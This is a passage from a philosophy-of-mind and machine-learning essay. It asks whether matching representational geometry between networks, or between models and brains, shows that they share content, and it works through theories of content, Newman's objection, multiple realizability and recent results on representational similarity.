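Focusing on this internal factor does not much help someone who wants geometry to reveal content. The factor is a conceptual role, and the pet and prey networks differ in role despite having identical geometry. Jerry Fodor raised a separate objection, that what remains of meaning without its relation to the world may not be meaning, just as subtracting colour from redness does not leave colourless redness. Block considers this a dispute about words and is willing to call the internal factor a determinant of meaning.

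Harman includes relations to things in the world in the role itself, so his theory doesn't need a second factor. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, calls these roles "long-arm", in contrast to "short-arm" roles, which stop at the skin. The twins have different long-arm roles because one deals with H₂O and the other with XYZ. Both the two-factor and long-arm versions need information about the surroundings that a similarity index does not contain.

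### Causal and informational theories

On the simplest causal theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed a related view based on information, in which a state can represent deer because it indicates that a deer is present. The two hidden layers have exactly the same causes, so on a simple theory of this kind, the two deer states have the same content regardless of what the readouts do.

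This verdict does not depend on the distances. If someone rewired one layer so that the state for deer was close to the state for dogs, but each state kept its usual cause, the content would not change. A network that responded to five models of car with the same five activation vectors would have the same geometry but different content. Showing both systems the same photographs rules out such cases, but only by adding something from outside the geometry, as Laakso and Cottrell's colour samples did.

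Causal theories also face what Fodor called the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to AI models. A hare seen at dusk might produce the same state as a rabbit, just as the husky produced the same state as the wolf. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about rabbits-or-hares-at-dusk, and the network has made no mistake. A related difficulty is that the theory has to explain why the state is about the rabbit and not another link in the causal chain, such as the pattern of light or the pixels of the photograph.

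A similarity score cannot settle either question, because the activation vectors are the same whichever answer is right. Fodor's own solution was that hares cause the state only because rabbits do. If rabbits stopped causing it, hares would stop too, but rabbits would still cause it if hares stopped. To check this, a researcher would have to change how the network responds to one animal and see whether its response to the other changes. Comparing two unaltered networks does not test this.

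Robert Cummins raises a more basic objection in *Interpretational Semantics*. Cognitive scientists use representations to explain how a system gets into states that vary with the world. That explanation would be empty if representing were the same thing as varying with the world.

### Teleosemantics

Teleosemantic theories add that a state's content depends on its function. According to Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book is the classic statement, that function comes from how states of that kind helped earlier systems succeed. A state whose function concerns rabbits can therefore misrepresent a hare as a rabbit when a hare triggers it. Dretske's later work likewise ties content to what a state has the function of indicating.

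Since functions come from history, a thing without a history seems to have no representations. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Swampman's states would have the same geometry as the person's, but on the classic theory they would not be about anything.

If evolution were the only source of functions, AI models would have no functions to ground their content, because they did not evolve. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds two other sources, learning with feedback and contribution to a system's own survival. As Landau and Keren describe his view, Swampman starts without settled content but can acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from success and failure. The pet and prey networks received such feedback during training, so they can have representations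 too.

Later theories also emphasise a representation's consumers, the parts of a system that use it. The pet network's readout uses only the second unit, and it succeeds because that unit is high for animals that people keep. Likewise, the prey network's readout uses only the first unit, which is high for animals that people hunt. The same activation vector therefore guides different tasks in the two networks, which gives a teleosemanticist a reason to assign it different contents in each. The networks' perfect score partly reflects variation that each readout ignores.

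Whether the two networks share content is less clear if the hidden layer's original training counts. Suppose the engineer first trained it to identify species. Its states might then have the function of indicating deer in both networks, and each readout would use this shared content in a new way. The same question arises for large AI models, since developers often train a general model first and adapt copies of it to particular tasks. In either case, the answer depends on the history and use of the states, so a network with quite different distances between its states could have states with the same function.

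### Structural resemblance

The remaining family of theories gives geometry the largest role. In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that an internal representation of a square need not be square, as long as it is more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a taste, for example. They called this match between the relations among representations and the relations among the things represented "second-order isomorphism". In their experiment, people judged how similar fifteen US states were in shape, sometimes from their names alone and sometimes from outlines, and the two patterns of judgements were much alike.

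Philosophers including Gerard O'Brien, Jon Opie and, in his later work, Cummins developed theories of content in which a state represents part of the world because the relations among internal states preserve relations among things in the world. The usual example is a map, where the relative distances between points on the paper match those on the ground. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), philosophers have explored applying such theories to large language models as well as earlier networks.

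In its simplest version, the theory makes content depend on structure alone. Two networks with identical geometry then have identical content, because anything that shares its structure with one shares it with the other. The pet and prey networks would represent exactly the same things, but they would also represent everything else with that structure. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 that any collection of things can be organized to have a given structure, provided it has the right number of members.

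### Newman's objection

*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) responds to Bertrand Russell's argument that we can know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic qualities. For example, Russell held that we can infer from differences among the notes we hear that their causes form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves.

Newman says that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. His example is a group of people and a drawing that has a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, but the dots need not resemble people, and being joined by a line need not resemble acquaintance.

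Any collection of things can be given any structure that has the same number of members. We pair the things one-to-one with the structure's members, in any way, and define a relation that holds between two things exactly when their partners are related in the structure. So the claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure conveys only how many things there are.

The construction works for distances too. We can label five teacups dog, cat, rabbit, pheasant and deer, and define the "distance" between two cups as the distance between the corresponding points in the pet network. The cups and the network then have identical geometry, wherever the cups stand.

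Newman argues that excluding such relations as artificial does not save Russell's view, because once the pairing has given the things names, we can define relations that are more than lists of pairs. For example, if four events are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between a and each of the others, and between no other pair. This relation is real but trivial, so Russell's defender must say that the right relation is an important one. But nobody can judge a relation's importance knowing only which things it connects. Newman concludes that we need direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as being close together in a causal order, before we can learn much from structure.

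Similarity scores between networks remain informative despite the objection, because researchers choose the relation in advance, such as Euclidean distance between activation vectors, and two networks can easily fail to match on it. The objection applies to inferring what a network represents from its internal structure. That inference requires specifying a relation among things in the world and explaining why it is the relevant one. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* draws a corresponding distinction between two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations fit the theory, which tells us only how many objects there are. On the second, we know a particular structure, which is far from trivial but leaves open which objects occupy its places.

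### When a system uses its structure

Shea accepts that mere correspondence is easy to obtain. The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the settlements, rivers and mountains of India before British surveyors drew a map, because some way of pairing them always exists. The surveyors' achievement was to produce a correspondence that people could use.

He therefore requires that the system's processing be systematically sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's tasks. The correspondence determines content when it also helps explain how the system performs those tasks. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One can define a relation among the calls that corresponds to how high off the ground each predator usually lives, but the monkeys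 do nothing with that relation, so the calls do not represent height. In rats, by contrast, hippocampal cells that fire at neighbouring places come to activate one another. Rats use this pattern to find short routes to food, and it works because it corresponds to which places are near each other.

Under Shea's conditions, the pet network's geometry would not determine its content, because the readout checks only whether one unit exceeds a threshold and ignores the distances between animals. The correlation between the second unit and pets might still determine content. The geometry could matter if the readout instead classified a new animal by its nearest neighbours, since that depends on distances. A similarity score would be the same with either readout. Shea also limits the theory to representations simpler than beliefs and desires, so applying it to the concepts people reason with requires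 further argument.

Work on the mathematics of AI models leaves the same gap. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) gives formal interpretations for vectors in such models, but it assumes that some vectors represent objects instead of deriving this from their mathematical structure.

### Symmetry and matching from the inside

Even if we know that a space of points represents these animals, and that distance stands for similarity, we may not know which point represents which animal. This happens when the space is symmetrical, as with the square of four prototypes.

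In general, suppose that σ moves the points of a space onto one another without changing any distance:

d(σ(x), σ(y)) = d(x, y), for all points x and y

If an assignment of contents to points fits the distances, then applying σ before assigning the contents fits them equally well. The pet network would have this problem if the rabbit were removed. The other four points form a parallelogram, and a half-turn swaps the dog with the deer and the cat with the pheasant. The pets and the game animals therefore trade places without changing any of the distances.

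The rabbit breaks the symmetry because it is 3.2 units from the dog but only 2.2 from the deer. Churchland expected real figures to be irregular in this way, so that only one pairing fits. In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) tested the idea with a program called ABSURDIST, which uses only the distances within each of two systems to match the items in one to the items in the other.

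The program gives every possible pair of items a strength C between 0 and 1, starting near 0.5. A pair gains support when its members have similar distances to other items that also seem to correspond. For two systems of n items each, the support for pairing q with x is

support(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q,r) − D(x,y)|) · C(r,y) / (n − 1)

where D is a distance within one system, and the sum covers every r other than q and every y other than x. Rival pairings that involve q or x count against the pair. In the main simulations, support had a weight of 0.4 and competition a weight of 0.6, and the program updated all the strengths 4,000 times.

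Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random in a square, copied them to make a second system, and shifted the copies slightly. With 0.3 percent noise, their program matched every item correctly in fewer than half of the runs with three items, in 74 percent with five, and in 92 percent with fifteen. Larger systems were easier to match because each item had a more distinctive set of relations. With 0.6 percent noise, the program matched all fifteen items in only 17 percent of runs, but a random pairing would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts.

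The program also handled a near-symmetry, in which two items in one system had the same four distances to the rest (187, 278, 333 and 400), though not to the same items. It distinguished them every time by working out the other pairings as well.

These results show that a system's internal relations can be enough to match it with another system. They undermine the argument that two people with different beliefs could never have corresponding concepts. Correspondence requires more than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may resemble Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two do not correspond if John's concept of a crocodile is a better match for hers.

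However, the simulated systems were much more alike than most real ones. If the noise percentages refer to the width of the square, the two sets of distances would correlate above 0.999 even at 0.6 percent noise. Townsend's colour networks matched less closely than that, even when they had the same labels. Other algorithms may work despite larger differences, and researchers have since translated between the embeddings of different AI models without labelled pairs. But the 2002 results do not establish that matching without labelled pairs should work in general.

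Matching two systems also does not reveal what either is about. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that their program can show that Joan's mushroom concept corresponds to John's without showing what in the world it corresponds to. The program would pair the teacups with the animals perfectly, and it would also pair an Earthling's thoughts with a twin's and the pet network's deer with the prey network's deer. They suggest extending it to match concepts with measurable objects in the world, but someone would first have to choose which objects and which relation among them to measure, and Newman showed that structure does not determine that choice.

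Outside information helps the program a great deal. Without it, the program got 31 percent of pairings right in a test with fifteen items and 0.6 percent noise. Giving the program one correct pairing raised accuracy far above 35.6 percent, the most it could have reached if this had fixed only that pairing, because each correct pairing helps determine the others. Combining internal distances with the items' absolute positions also worked better than using either alone. Goldstone and Rogosky conclude that relations within a system and connections to the world reinforce each other. A few well-established links between internal states and the world could therefore make a matching geometry much more informative.

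### How far Landau and Keren's argument reaches

Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem and teleosemantics to criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They object to inferring from rising similarity scores that models are converging on the structure of reality, though they accept the engineering practice of calling any internal encoding a representation. In their view, the scores show that models organise inputs similarly, but do not determine what a state is about or distinguish a correct representation from an error or a mere correlation. They conclude that alignment evidence "does not by itself warrant conclusions about what those models represent".

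They allow for a more modest reading, on which different models converge on a shared statistical model of the structure behind their observations, and say that their concern is with the stronger, metaphysical one. But how modest a claim sounds does not determine whether their argument applies to it. Three claims about two image models illustrate this:

| Claim | What it requires | Does the argument apply? |
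|---|---|---|
| Their distances among these photographs match | two tables of distances | no |
| Their distances also match how often the animals appear together in the training photographs | a third table, which one can measure | no |
| Both have a state that is about rabbits | an account of what makes a state about rabbits | yes |

The claim about rabbits faces the disjunction problem as directly as any claim about ultimate reality. Even the phrase "statistical model of reality" is ambiguous. It could mean only that a model's geometry correlates with certain statistics, which researchers can check. It could also mean that the model represents those statistics and could be wrong about them, but then we need to know whether they are statistics of the world or of the training data. Suppose dogs and sofas appear together more often in online photographs than in life. A model that reflects the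 photographs is either wrong about the world or right about the photographs, and its agreement with another model trained on similar photographs cannot show which.

Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models can look more aligned because they offer more chances for accidental matches, and that many reported effects disappear after correcting for this. They take this as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. But the two problems are separate, because better statistics can remove accidental matches, while two networks that represent hares at the same point as rabbits would still do so with perfect data.

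Their argument is strongest against the idea that alignment determines content. It is weaker against the idea that alignment is evidence of shared content, since evidence need not determine what it is evidence for. A match supports shared content to the extent that this ratio is above 1:

P(match | same content) / P(match | different content)

For the pet and prey networks, the ratio is exactly 1. The engineer copied the hidden layer, so the two layers would match whatever content the readouts' training gave them. The ratio could be higher for two networks that learned separately. Townsend's colour networks, for example, matched more closely when they had learned the same labels, so a high score was good evidence that they had learned the same task. On a teleosemantic theory, the task helps to determine the content. To use a match as evidence of shared content, one therefore needs to know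 how the two systems came to have their geometry and how often systems with different contents would have matched anyway.

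## Whether the same function needs the same geometry

A match between two systems' geometries is better evidence of shared content if systems with the same content usually have similar geometries. Many philosophers would not expect this, because they accept multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical or structural arrangements can realize the same kind of mental state. If geometries are among those arrangements, a low similarity score does not show that two systems have different kinds of mental states.

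### The argument from octopuses

Hilary Putnam introduced the thesis in 1967 to attack the view that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, but their nervous systems are very different. If pain were a brain state, all these animals would have to be in the same physical-chemical state whenever they felt pain, and so would any robot or Martian that could feel it. Putnam thought this almost certainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that some mental kinds can be realized by distinct physical kinds. The second is that a mental kind that can be realized in this way is not identical to any one of those physical kinds. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

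Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to every science above physics. Reducing psychology to physics would require laws that link each psychological kind to a physical kind. If pain has many physical realizations, the physical side of its law is a long list of alternatives, and Fodor thought such a list was very unlikely to appear in any genuine law of physics.

In an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, an American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. We can predict the next digit from what the pedestrian saw and knows. But people can learn the emergency number, and find out about an emergency, in countless ways that have little in common physiologically. A theory that described only neurons and muscles would therefore miss the generalisation that people who know of an emergency and know the number tend to call it. By the same reasoning, two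 callers could share the relevant beliefs even if their brains scored low on a similarity index.

### How different the realizations really are

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that the argument compares minds and brains at different levels of detail. It uses a description of pain loose enough to cover both people and octopuses, but a description of brains precise enough to separate them. The two nervous systems have a good deal in common when described loosely, and human and octopus pain probably differ when described precisely. Bechtel and Mundale also point out that neuroscientists have learned much about human vision by studying other species.

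Lawrence Shapiro, another critic, argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realizations of the corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. If two devices differ in ways that matter to how they work, they may have so little in common that the only laws covering both are "numbingly dull", such as the law that all mousetraps can catch mice. Either way, Shapiro says, Fodor doesn't get the single interesting kind he needed, one with truly different realizations.

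Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suggest that multiple realization remains popular because people think of the mind as a program, and a program can run on many kinds of hardware. They answer that thinking may resemble computing without having all its features, just as digestion turns inputs into outputs without making the stomach a computer.

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function limits what kinds of system can perform it. Neurons do much more than send electrical pulses, and their chemistry and energy supply are closely tied to how they process information. A chip that copied only a neuron's pulses would therefore leave out part of what the neuron does. But Cao makes an exception for very specific capacities under restricted conditions, where far fewer properties matter. Most comparisons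 between AI models and brains concern capacities of this kind, such as recognising objects in photographs, so the exception covers the most common uses of similarity scores.

### Is geometry hardware or function?

A representational geometry is an abstract description, so neurons and silicon can have the same one, as can layers of different widths. Geometry therefore counts as functional when compared with the physical material. But it is also a means of producing a system's outputs, and different geometries might produce the same outputs. The multiple realizability argument applies to geometry only when function is defined by those outputs.

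Under Shapiro's test for corkscrews, a difference in geometry matters only if it changes something the system does. As with conceptual roles, this requires something downstream to respond to the difference. Judging how alike two animals are may require specific distances between their representations that naming the animals does not. How much of the geometry the function requires therefore depends on how finely we describe the function. For simple networks, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much the geometry can vary under each description.

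### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that harder tasks have fewer possible solutions, which they call the contravariance principle. A network can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background in a great many ways. There are far fewer ways to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories, so two networks that succeed at this are more likely to resemble each other and the visual system of a monkey.

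Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. This definition makes the principle a tautology, as they say themselves. But the principle concerns only how many solutions remain, and the few solutions to a hard task could still be very different from one another. Cao and Yamins present it as a heuristic and allow that it can fail. For example, a brain structure may owe its form to an accident of evolutionary history, in which case a model trained on the same task need not share it.

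Yamins and the computer scientist Aran Nayebi go beyond the tautology in *Contravariance Theory*, which proves theorems about what the remaining solutions have in common. They distinguish two relations between corresponding layers. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one layer's activations into the other's without losing information:

z_B = T z_A + a

Two layers are strongly aligned if each unit in one has its own counterpart in the other, with the same activations up to a constant factor. Networks A and C from the opening example are weakly but not strongly aligned, because C's first unit mixes both of A's units.

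The first theorem, called weak–strong equivalence, depends on what happens between layers. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Each unit's output therefore has a bend where its input crosses zero. If A and C applied ReLU to their units, A's outputs would bend where its first or second unit crosses zero. One of C's outputs would bend where A's first unit equals 4/3 of its second. No weighted sum of A's outputs bends there, so the next layers of the two networks could not be weakly aligned, provided that they use these units and that inputs fall on both sides of the bend. Conversely, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, the units they use must match one to one at the earlier layer. The theorem gives a minimum:

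share of A's units with a counterpart in B ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in A's layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can solve the task. The number m is the paper's measure of task hardness. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600, at least 60 percent of the units must match.

A second result, "zippering", requires weak alignment only at the last layer. The proof works backwards from there. Two weakly aligned layers compute essentially the same function, each as a weighted sum of nonlinear units in the layer before. If neither network has redundant units, there is generally only one way to write that function as such a sum, so the units of the earlier layer must match. The same reasoning then applies one layer further back. The exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights.

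### What the theorems assume

The zippering theorem requires both networks to be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit in a layer is redundant. Yamins and Nayebi infer that much of the capacity added to larger models is useful, because making models larger continues to help. They speculate that evolution favours minimality in brains because it saves energy. They have not measured minimality in either case, and list doing so as future work. They also leave open whether training might steer networks toward the rare exceptions, although they see no reason to expect it.

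Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so the paper also proves an approximate version:

share of matching units ≥ 1 − e² · (L₁² · L₂² · …) / ((1 − θ)² · d)

Here e is the mismatch at the last layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match, and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step back. These limits multiply, so if L were 3 at each of five steps, the squared mismatch could grow by a factor of up to 59,049, and the guarantee would be useless unless the last layers agreed almost exactly. The paper does not calculate L for any standard type of network.

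The theorems also concern units, and duplicating units or scaling them unequally can change the distances even when every unit has a counterpart. Minimality rules out duplicates, but in ReLU networks it doesn't rule out unequal scaling. Two networks can therefore meet every guarantee of the theorems and still have a low RSA score on their raw activations. The paper proposes removing these effects before comparing geometries, so that only a core shaped by the task remains.

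### Same output, different geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks simple enough to describe completely. A two-layer linear network multiplies an input x by a table of weights W₁ to get the hidden activation vector, and multiplies that by a second table W₂, the readout, to get the output:

h = W₁x and y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

Now choose any invertible matrix Q and change both sets of weights:

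W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

The new output is W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x. Since Q⁻¹Q cancels, this equals the old output for every input. But each hidden vector h has become Qh, and unless Q is a rotation or reflection, the distances between hidden vectors can change a lot.

Networks A and C can serve as an example. Let A's first layer pass its two inputs on unchanged, and let its readout add the two units, so that W₂ = (1, 1). The recoding that turned A into C is a choice of Q:

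Q = [ 10, −40/3 ; 0, 1/3 ]

Q⁻¹ = [ 0.1, 4 ; 0, 3 ]

The semicolons separate rows. C's readout is then

W₂Q⁻¹ = (1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0, 1 × 4 + 1 × 3) = (0.1, 7)

| | A's hidden vector | A's output | C's hidden vector | C's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (0, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 | (0, 0) | 0.1 × 0 + 7 × 0 = 0 |
| wolf | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | (10, 0) | 0.1 × 10 + 7 × 0 = 1 |
| car | (4, 3) | 4 + 3 = 7 | (0, 1) | 0.1 × 0 + 7 × 1 = 7 |

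The outputs agree for every input, although RSA gave the two hidden layers a score of −0.64. A harder task would not prevent this mismatch, because Q cancels out regardless of which function the network computes.

Braun and colleagues show that networks can perform the same function with different internal geometry. In their first example, a linear network receives an arbitrary code for each item and outputs the item's place in a hierarchy of categories. They chose one of the perfect solutions to this task, in which the hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant. The hierarchy cannot be inferred from the similarities between these vectors. They then trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, and rearranged its hidden vectors for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

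These examples do not contradict Yamins and Nayebi, because each falls outside their theorems. Linear networks have no bends that would identify individual units. The ReLU network with the elephants kept its labels, but this does not require its last layer to stay weakly aligned with the original. Braun and colleagues also change ReLU networks in ways that preserve the output exactly, by duplicating units or adding units that nothing downstream uses. The theorems' minimality condition rules out both. They can also rescale a unit and compensate in the readout, which the theorems allow because strong alignment does not depend on the scale of each unit.

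### Why noise in the weights matters

If so many geometries work equally well, it is puzzling that trained systems often end up with similar ones. Braun and colleagues considered whether some geometries generalise better or are less affected by noise.

Generalisation does not explain it in their linear networks, because A and C give the same output for every input and so make the same errors on new data. Input noise also affects them equally. An error of ξ in the input changes the output by W₂W₁ξ, and Q leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged.

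Noise in the weights is different. An error in the readout weights does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and an error in the first layer's weights does more damage when the readout weights are large. With the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the expected extra error grows with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where H is the table of hidden vectors. For A, the sum of squared activations is 26 and the sum of squared readout weights is 2, which makes 28. For C, the two sums are 101 and 49, which makes 150. So C computes the same function but is more than five times as sensitive to errors in its weights.

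The lowest possible value for this task is about 14.1. To reach it, a network must place dog, wolf and car on a straight line, spaced in proportion to their outputs of 0, 1 and 7. This arrangement can only be rotated or reflected, so the task now determines the distances. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. They prove that in two-layer linear networks generally, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights all share one table of dot products. In their tests on ReLU networks, duplicated, rescaled or idle units also made the networks more sensitive to this noise, although duplicates did less harm because their errors partly averaged out.

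This could explain why brains and AI models might have similar geometries, since synapses are noisy and many training methods favour small weights. But Braun and colleagues stress that such a preference is a bias of particular systems, and that nobody should assume it without a reason. Different preferences can also lead to different geometries. For example, minimising the weights of both layers gives a unique geometry too, but generally not the one most robust to noise in the weights. The two geometries are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

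The type of solution also affects what similarity scores mean. Braun and colleagues let simulated networks move among solutions that all computed the same function. For networks with flexible geometries, RSA scores varied unpredictably, even between networks with the same function. Scores from linear mappings depended more on the type of solution than on whether two networks computed the same function. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing something about what shaped each system besides the task.

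### When outputs are nearly the same

Classifiers and language models produce more than a single answer. They give a probability to every possible answer, and this finer description of their function determines more of the geometry. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models in which the probability of answer y for input x is proportional to

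exp( f(x) · g(y) )

Here f(x) is the activation vector in the model's last layer and g(y) is a vector that the model stores for each answer. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and answer, there is an invertible matrix A such that

f(x) = A f′(x), for every input x

The proof requires the vectors to spread across all the dimensions of the layer. This condition is usually easy for language models to meet. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, many more than the number of dimensions in its last layer. But even exactly equal probabilities guarantee only a linear relation, like the one between A and C, which need not preserve distances.

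Nielsen and colleagues then show that the guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only nearly equal. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities. In their construction, two models arrange the same answers in a different order. Suppose that a model has a two-dimensional last layer and four answers at equal distances around a circle:

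| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | cat | dog | truck | ship |
| Model 2 | cat | truck | dog | ship |

Each photograph's activation vector has length 1 and points in the direction of its correct answer. No linear map turns Model 1's arrangement into Model 2's, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and the cat is opposite the truck in Model 1 but opposite the dog in Model 2.

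The models' probabilities depend on the length of the answer vectors. At length 3, both models are about 91 percent sure that a photograph of a cat shows a cat, but Model 1 gives "dog" a probability of 4.5 percent and Model 2 gives it 0.2 percent. At length 15, the probability of "dog" is about three in ten million in Model 1 and one in ten trillion in Model 2. These probabilities differ by a factor of millions, but the KL divergence between the models is tiny because both are almost certain of "cat". In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the answer vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a score that equals 1 for linearly related representations stayed at about 0.001.

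They found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one model, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. The two models had almost the same loss on test images (1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had a similarity score of only 0.55. The pair shows that equally good models can have dissimilar representations, but it is not an example of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

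Nielsen and colleagues define another distance between models, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and prove that representations must be similar if this distance is small enough. The logarithms preserve the difference between probabilities of three in ten million and one in ten trillion. Whether Models 1 and 2 have the same function thus depends on whether we count how they rank answers they almost never give. This ranking hardly matters to someone who wants labels for photographs, but it is most of the evidence about whether a model treats cats as more like dogs than like trucks.

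### What a network reads out and what it could read out

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity, whereas Braun and colleagues show that networks can have the same representations but different functions. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because the two papers use the same words for different things.

For Almudévar and Ortega, functional similarity concerns what an ideal readout could extract, whereas Braun and colleagues ask what the network's actual readout produces. The papers also differ on representations. Almudévar and Ortega count two as similar if each can be reconstructed from the other by an allowed type of map, while Braun and colleagues compare tables of dot products. Two pairs of networks from earlier in the discussion come out differently:

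| | Pet and prey networks | Networks A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear map reconstruct each representation from the other? | yes | yes |
| Could ideal linear readouts perform the same tasks? | yes | yes |
| Are the tables of dot products the same? | yes | no |
| Do the actual outputs agree? | no | yes, with the readouts above |

The first two rows follow Almudévar and Ortega's definitions, and the last two follow those of Braun and colleagues. Reusing a model's hidden layer for a new purpose requires the first kind of result, and predicting what the model will do also requires knowing its actual readout.

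Almudévar and Ortega tested their claim on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. They counted two layers as functionally similar if a small trained connection could substitute one for the other, in both directions, while keeping more than 95 percent of the accuracy. The probability of functional similarity approached 1 as the representations came closer to being perfectly reconstructible from each other. Many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar, as their theory predicts.

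How much two networks can differ and still be functionally similar depends on the task. On photographs sorted into 100 detailed classes within 20 broad groups, pairs of layers were almost always at least as functionally similar for the broad groups as for the detailed classes. Distinguishing more classes requires the networks to share more information. In the extreme case, where the task is to reconstruct the whole input, functional and representational similarity are the same by Almudévar and Ortega's definitions.

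### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can agree on every output and still differ in how they would change. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs.

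The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. Kumar and colleagues built a second network with the same architecture and random starting weights, then trained it in the standard way, by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. This second network reproduced the skull almost perfectly.

They then plotted each hidden unit's activation across all the pixels as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units formed a disorderly patchwork that became symmetrical only in the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the image. The disorder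 remained when the researchers recombined the units in other ways, so the choice of axes alone did not explain it.

A table of distances should reveal part of this difference. Pixels that mirror each other should have similar activation vectors in the Picbreeder network's early layers, but not in the trained network's. Kumar and colleagues say that the Picbreeder network "*does know*" that the skull is symmetric, but a more cautious description is that it uses one mechanism to draw both sides. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have disorganised representations, but their evidence for this is much weaker. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese.

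The internal difference affects learning. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built small networks by hand to compute the V-shaped function y = |x|, with a single weight controlling the slope of both arms. They trained these networks, and ordinary trained networks that computed the same function, on positive values of x only, repeatedly switching between a different slope and the original one. The hand-built networks preserved the left arm much better, even though this training did not include it. Picbreeder networks showed a similar advantage over trained networks that drew the same images. New networks trained to imitate the organised representations also forgot less, which suggests that the representations themselves made the difference. The protection failed when the new training didn't fit the network's organisation, or when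 the new slope was too far from the old one.

By Shapiro's test, this difference is unlike the one between steel and aluminium corkscrews, because it affects something the networks do. Anyone who says the two skull networks have the same function must therefore exclude learning from the function. This is reasonable if we only want a picture of a skull. It is harder to justify for concepts, because part of having the concept DOG is that learning about some dogs can change what one expects of others.

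## Comparisons between trained AI models

Networks that do the same job can have very different internal geometries, so only measurement can show whether real models end up with similar ones. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that they do, and that the similarity increases as models become more capable. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their version, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and models that learn from enough of them come to represent the world that produced them.

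### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training data and objective (the quantity that training tries to improve). They grouped the models by performance on a range of visual tasks, then used mutual nearest neighbours on photographs of places to measure similarity within each group. The best-performing models resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied more.

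Vision models and language models cannot process the same inputs, so Huh and colleagues compared them by giving Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models. The score was the share of an image's ten nearest images whose captions were also among the ten nearest to its own caption. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models better, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

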